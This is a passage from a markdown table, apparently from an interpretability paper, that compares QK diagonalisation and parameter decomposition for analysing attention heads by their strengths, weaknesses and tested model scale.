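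| QK diagonalisation | One partner for each query feature | Treats each head separately | GPT-2 Small, for a related method that prunes pairs |
| Parameter decomposition | Resists feature splitting; includes position; spans heads | Fails under strong adversarial ablation; varies between seeds | 67 million parameters |
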